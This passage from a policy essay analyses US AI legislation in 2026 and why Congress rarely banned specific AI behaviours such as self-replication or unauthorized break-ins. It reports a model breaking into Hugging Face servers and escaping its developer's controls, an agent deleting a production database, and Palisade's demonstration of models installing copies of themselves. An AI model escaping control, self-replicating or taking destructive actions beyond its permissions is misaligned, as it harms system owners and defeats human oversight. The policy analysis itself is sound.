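On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies it had advocated since June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that, under the draft, the government could stop the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have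 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls".

Two of these three sources of risk are close to Russell's concerns, but neither would let the government stop a model without the prospect of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in involved both a cyberattack and an escape from controls, but the government would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen to stop the model afterwards.

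The harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft match those in the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue the order, while Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A judge is less likely than a cabinet secretary to act out of political hostility to a company. Anthropic had reason to worry about such hostility after the order against Fable 5. But under the draft, the model could stay in use while the government prepared its case.

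Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment, so one that saw alarming results halfway through could apparently wait until the end. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator might still lose its next contract if its report was harsh.

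The requirement that the danger be "imminent" may be the hardest to meet, because a test can show that a model is able to help design a virus but not that somebody is about to ask it to. A judge could read the word broadly and treat the danger as imminent if it would begin on the day of release. On a stricter reading, the government would need a known plot or a model already in circulation, so it could rarely block a model before its release.

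Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. No current statute expressly lets the government block a model, but in June the Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline within hours without going to a judge. If Congress prescribed a court procedure, a company that received a similar order could argue that lawmakers had meant the procedure to be the only route. Hashim's claim is therefore plausible, although the June order's own legal basis was doubtful.

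Anthropic promised to revise the part of its leaked AI safety bill that would override some state laws, conceding that the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The revision would not change the test for blocking a model.

### What someone would have to prove

| Proposal | What must be shown | Who must show it | When it applies |
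|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's red lines | The system will not commit a forbidden act, or has committed one | The provider before release, and probably the government after an incident | Before release and after a violation |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training uses at least 10^25 operations | The government | Before harm, during development |
| Sanders–Casar capability ban | The system is superintelligent or has a precursor trait | The government, at least in a criminal trial | Before harm, once the ability exists |
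| Sanders–Casar charters | The company and its system meet the department's rules | The company | Before development and before release |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The model is unsafe | The government, subject to a challenge in court | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act | There is an imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | Before catastrophe, during development or after release |
| Anthropic's draft | There is an imminent catastrophic risk from a listed source | The government, to a judge | Before catastrophe, before or after release |
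| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | The homeland security secretary | After an incident, though not necessarily after harm |

The proposals would treat a hypothetical model differently if it broke into well-defended networks whenever a tester asked but had never done so unasked. The Sanders–Casar bill would make owning the model illegal. Russell's list would leave it on the market because the networks' owners had consented to every intrusion. Under Anthropic's draft or the FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend on whether the government could show that somebody would soon use the model for an attack costing more than $1 billion.

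A less skilled model that had once entered a stranger's server without being told to, and done no damage, would get nearly the opposite treatment. Russell would withdraw it at once. The homeland security secretary could probably call the episode a loss of control and order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act. But neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act would allow an order unless the intrusion pointed to a catastrophe. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban both this model and the obedient one, because it bans capabilities whether or not anyone gave permission to use them.

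A capability ban therefore requires the least evidence of danger and would mistakenly remove the largest number of useful products. A power to block models over imminent catastrophe would mistakenly remove few, but officials would have to predict a disaster and persuade someone else that they are right. The Senate negotiators' version could resemble either, depending on how they define "unsafe".

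The Associated Press described the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. Its drafters would first have to define "recursive self-improvement", a term the current bill uses once without defining.

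## Why Congress rarely wrote behavioral bans

As of early December 2026, no known bill in Congress would force a company to withdraw an AI system because it had copied itself or broken into a computer without authorization. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest, but it bans the ability to hack, whether or not a system has ever used it.

| Bill | Behavior or ability it names | Forbidden? | What triggers action | Is withdrawal mandatory? | Status |
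|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Self-replication, scheming, loss of control | No | Training above 10^26 operations | No | In a Senate committee as of June 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to copy out weights or gain unauthorized access | No | The developer learns of an incident | No | In a House committee since June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control, unauthorized removal of weights | No | An imminent catastrophic risk | Only if the commerce secretary orders it | In House committee since July 2026 |
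| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, concealment, interference with a shutdown | No | A covered incident | Only if the homeland security secretary orders it | In a House committee as of late November 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Hacking, deception and automating AI research, among others | Yes, as abilities | A system shows one of the traits | Yes, in effect | Introduced in September 2026 |
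| Block Nuclear Launch Act | Nuclear launch without meaningful human control | Yes, through a ban on spending | Federal spending on it | No | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Nuclear clause in the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill | Deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Yes, for the Defense Department | Use of AI for the decision | No | Out of committee in June 2026, not yet law |

Members of Congress seldom explain why they left something out of a bill, so most of the evidence about their reasons is indirect. Congress has passed very few laws on AI, and a behavioral ban would probably have failed along with most other proposals. Opposition from companies or the president could explain why a ban would not pass, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody proposed one. A member can introduce a bill without anyone's agreement, and many introduce bills that have little chance of passing,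 as Sanders and Casar did.

### The behaviors are hard to define and measure

A law that takes products off the market needs a clear boundary, but whether either of Russell's acts crosses it depends on who authorized what. Regulators in 2023 also had few ways to detect those acts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Amodei told the subcommittee that if nobody could measure the risks, all the regulatory machinery would be "a rubber stamp". A member who took that seriously would have funded tests first and left any bans for later, which is roughly what Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does.

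Loose definitions do cause political trouble, but lawmakers can fix them without dropping a ban. In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from some chatbots. The digital rights group EFF warned that the original wording could cover nearly every AI chatbot or search tool. After such criticism, lawmakers kept the ban but narrowed it to "AI companions", systems designed to simulate friendship or other emotional relationships.

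Members have also accepted much vaguer language than a ban on self-replication would need. The 2023 nuclear bill depends on the phrase "meaningful human control", which it only partly defines, and it still had 25 cosponsors in the House. The Kill Switch Act's "loss-of-control scenario" can cover almost any unintended goal. Moran's reporting bill describes acts very similar to both of Russell's, so drafters can evidently put such acts into words.

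An overly broad definition does more harm in a ban than in a reporting requirement. If Moran's definition is too broad, a developer files some unnecessary reports, whereas under Russell's rule the developer loses its product. The nuclear bill's vagueness does little harm for another reason: it restricts one department that has no plans to do what the bill forbids. It is therefore plausible that members chose reporting over a ban because the behaviors are hard to define, even though they still named them. No sponsor appears to have given this reason publicly.

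### No visible harm had occurred

Congress often regulates after a disaster. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Self-replicating AI had not harmed anyone by 2023, so Congress had no similar disaster to respond to.

The witnesses described autonomous replication as a later danger. Amodei expected serious biological risks in two or three years and replication at an unspecified time after that. When Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, an early attempt to make chatbots act on the internet by themselves, Amodei said such systems were not yet particularly effective. Blumenthal took the danger seriously but said that a model spreading like a virus "seems a bit like science fiction".

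The senators also had more immediate concerns, all of them harms that a constituent might already have suffered. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses Congress's attention better than an election. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. Klobuchar asked about faked campaign videos and callers who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money.

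But members of Congress have not always waited for harm. They wrote a ban on AI launching nuclear missiles, though no AI system has done so. When a House committee recommended the first federal computer crime law in 1984, its report cited *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The film was not the only motive, since teenage hackers had broken into real computers the year before. Self-replication also had a frightening image. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that the picture of an out-of-control, self-replicating machine "rivets" people's attention.

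The break-ins of summer 2026 were a better test, and they drew attention from both the White House and Congress. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and followed the matter, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu and Moran presented their bill as a response to the break-ins, and Sanders and Casar cited AI's ability to hack in arguing for theirs.

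The news had much less effect on what the bills forbid. Lieu and Moran had drafted their bill before the news, and they introduced it without adding break-ins to the list of covered incidents. Sanders and Casar had put hacking on their list of banned traits by late September, but they listed it as an ability rather than a behavior.

It may be too early to judge. Congress had little more than four months between OpenAI's disclosure and early December, and an election fell during that time. The harm was also mild, since nobody died and Hugging Face rebuilt its own machines. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) wrote that the model was "just trying to finish its homework", which he found more frightening than malice. He also described an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. That deletion did more obvious damage than many break-ins, but neither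 of Russell's rules would have covered it if the agent had permission to use the database.

### Congress prefers to delegate

Blumenthal opened the 2023 hearing by saying he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. Leaving the details to an agency makes sense because few members of Congress have technical training, and models can become outdated while a committee is still studying them. Amodei wanted testing rules with "some living element", so that officials could replace tests that turned out not to work. Russell also wanted an agency. On this view, Congress expected specialists to write his list of forbidden acts, rather than rejecting the idea.

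A preference for delegation only partly explains the Kill Switch Act. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that officials would also decide which incidents count, but the bill gives them no express power to rewrite the definition of an incident. Lieu and Moran delegated the choice of whom to regulate but themselves listed the dangerous behaviors that count as triggers, so a preference for delegation cannot explain why the list omits copying and break-ins.

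Congress can also set a fixed rule and leave an agency to apply it. The Delaney Clause of 1958 bans any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence, but it may not weigh the additive's benefits against the risk. In 1977 the agency proposed banning saccharin, a popular artificial sweetener that had caused tumors in rats. Consumers protested, and Congress suspended the ban. A member of Congress who remembered this might hesitate to require the automatic withdrawal of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, though there is no direct evidence that any member reasoned this way.

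Hawley and Blumenthal wanted both agency regulation and lawsuits against AI companies. Blumenthal saw lawsuits as a check because, he warned, agencies often become "captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate". Hawley said that rights mean nothing to people who cannot get into court. The two senators' first AI bill, introduced a few weeks before the hearing, would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Their main alternative to a ban was to combine licensing with lawsuits. Lawsuits need an injured person, so they work better when a model defames someone than when it copies itself onto an idle server.

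### Companies and the White House resisted binding limits

At the 2023 hearing, Hawley argued that the industry was to blame. He said the companies leading in AI were largely those that had dominated social media, and that there had been "absolutely zero movement" to bring meaningful legislation on them to the Senate floor. He asked whether the leaders of both parties were willing to act. If companies with that much influence could discourage members from writing a ban, they would not need to defeat one in a vote.

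Evidence of such influence is stronger in the states. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. They may well do the same in Washington, but evidence from the states does not prove that they do.

The companies' leaders have often publicly asked for regulation. Amodei told senators in 2023 that a recall mechanism "seems like common sense". By September 2026 President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, which put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence.

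A company can ask for regulation and still oppose a strict version of it. It could sincerely support a recall power, for example, but want a threshold so high that the government would hardly ever use that power. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge stop a model only if a catastrophe were imminent, and the company argued in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop new releases altogether.

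Lobbying records would not show whether companies prevented such bans. Federal law requires lobbyists to report the issues and bills they worked on, but not which side they took. Until September 2026, lobbyists also had no known bill to oppose that would have withdrawn models for hacking. If companies prevented an earlier one, they did so either in private conversations or because members of Congress anticipated their objections, though both explanations are inferences.

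Negotiators have spent much of their effort on a related dispute over whether states or the federal government should regulate AI, which leaves less time to discuss what behavior to ban. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan outlined a revision on November 19 that would leave more protective state laws in place, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast.

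Biden and Trump both preferred voluntary measures, although Biden also imposed reporting duties by executive order. Trump's executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, yet ten days later his Commerce Department issued the order that took two Anthropic models offline. The administration seems to have objected less to having power over AI companies than to a law specifying when to use it. A behavioral ban with mandatory withdrawal would be such a law, and Trump could veto it. The possibility of a veto makes passage harder, but it would not prevent a Democrat from introducing a bill.

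### Members feared falling behind China

If the United States withdraws its best model after a violation and China does not, American customers might switch to a Chinese model, and American companies would lose revenue that pays for research. This argument has become stronger since 2023, when Russell, who had visited China a month before the hearing, told senators that Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. Three years later, Palisade used downloadable Chinese models to show that AI could break into servers and install working copies of itself.

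Sponsors of AI bills regularly promise not to hold the technology back. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and called for "achievable policy". Lieu wrote that he wanted America to lead in AI. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican who sponsors the House version of the GUARD Act, combined support for innovation with a call to protect children in *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (Office of Rep. Blake Moore, 2026). In these statements, none of them gave China as a reason to avoid a behavioral ban, so the link to China is only inferred.

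Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a pause than against Russell's rules. A pause would stop American developers from training larger models while Chinese developers carried on. American developers could still train models of any size under a ban on unauthorized break-ins. They would lose ground when a model broke the rule, and how much would depend on how long the model stayed off the market. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, but it might never have returned under Russell's condition for bringing a model back.

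The rivalry with China that supposedly keeps Congress from acting can also lead to more regulation. At the 2023 hearing, fear of China led Hawley to ask whether the government should ban Chinese components from the AI supply chain. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic was the harshest action the government had taken against an AI model. The department justified it partly by the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, including China's.

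### Existing law seemed sufficient

A member of Congress could reasonably have doubted that a ban on AI break-ins would add much to existing law. Breaking into computers is already a federal crime, victims can bring negligence claims under state law, and the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms. The June order also suggested that the government could take a model offline within hours without a new statute.

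Members who discussed the question in public mostly took the opposite view. In 2023 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Russell whether existing law was insufficient for AI. He said it was, and that existing enforcement was insufficient too. As an example, he estimated that telemarketers violate the federal Do Not Call list hundreds of billions of times a year, perhaps a trillion, with little consequence. The rule on unwanted calls is very clear, so his example also counts against relying on bright lines alone.

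Lieu rejected the argument in his August article. He wrote that the Commerce Department had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

The explanation that members thought existing law was enough has the least support. However, a member who thought so would have had no reason to introduce a bill, and perhaps none to speak about the issue, so this explanation may apply to some of the members who stayed silent.

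### Where Congress did write bright lines

Congress has been willing to set clear prohibitions on AI when the victims are easy to identify. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. It covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which a reasonable person could not tell from real images. The bill passed even though that standard leaves room for argument.

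The act applies to the people who publish such images and the platforms that host them, but it does not require anyone to withdraw the AI model that made the images. A bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced in June 2026 takes a similar approach to deepfakes more generally. It would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown has not authorized, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

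The GUARD Act goes further because it would ban a product for a whole group of users. The House version would bar minors from using AI companions, and companies could face criminal penalties for letting minors use companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), a North Carolina Democrat and co-sponsor. Twenty senators from both parties, including Hawley and Blumenthal, sponsored the Senate bill, and the Judiciary Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2026.

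U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) shows the bill's original text struck out, and that text contained something close to a behavioral ban. It would have fined companies up to $100,000 per offense for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "encourages, promotes, or coerces suicide", self-injury or imminent violence. It also would have barred chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers.

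Under the original text, a company that learned its chatbot was encouraging users to harm themselves would have had to fix the chatbot or stop offering it to avoid an offense. This is close to the choice Russell wanted to impose. The main difference is that the original text applied only if the company knew of the problem or ignored it, whereas Russell's rule would apply after any violation. The original bill therefore also shows how Congress could write a ban that does not remove a product over one failure its maker could not have known about.

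Even child safety bills meet familiar objections, though the GUARD Act advanced despite them. Civil liberties groups worried that the bill could keep children from using chatbots for homework and that heavy fines would make companies overcautious, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots*. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, urged Congress to reject "blanket bans" in favor of transparency and parental controls.

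These measures have identifiable victims, whose families can speak for them. McQue's report includes Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The measures also target a human wrongdoer or a defined product, and companies can comply by removing an image or checking a user's age while continuing the rest of their business.

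A ban on unprompted self-replication has none of these advantages. The future victims of self-replication do not know that they will be harmed. Software carries out the act, and its developer may not have intended it or even known about it. The same model may be answering millions of ordinary questions, and a company cannot make it comply by turning away one group of users.

Child safety also competes with AI safety for committee time. Stan reports that Cruz canceled a committee session because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The session was planned for before the August 2026 recess, and members would have amended and voted on AI legislation. Although it was not about a behavioral ban, its cancellation is the most direct evidence that a lawmaker put another kind of AI harm first. That summer a Senate committee advanced four bills to protect children online, including from AI chatbots,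 according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless".

### Whether Russell influenced the bills

Several bills resemble parts of Russell's testimony, but the resemblance does not show that he caused them. The nuclear bill cannot have come from his July 2023 testimony, because its sponsors had announced it three months earlier. Blumenthal also listed limits on AI in nuclear warfare among his own ideas before Russell spoke.

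The kill switch is a less clear case. Russell had taken the idea from guidelines published in 2018, and Microsoft had proposed "safety brakes" before the hearing. Lieu's article, which does not mention Russell, compares his bill to the shutoff devices in factories, subways and jet skis, and to federal recalls of food, toys and cars.

The original GUARD Act required chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they were not human. Hawley and Blumenthal could have taken the idea from Russell, whom they certainly heard, and whose spoken list began with an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. They could also have taken it from California, which had required some automated accounts to identify themselves since 2019, from the European Commission, which had proposed a similar rule for chatbots in 2021, or from the parents and advocates who wanted the bill.

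Better evidence of Russell's influence would be a sponsor who credited him, a staff member who described using his testimony, or unusual wording shared by both texts. Sherman's office credited a different adviser, Nate Soares, writing that Sherman had developed his research bill in consultation with him.
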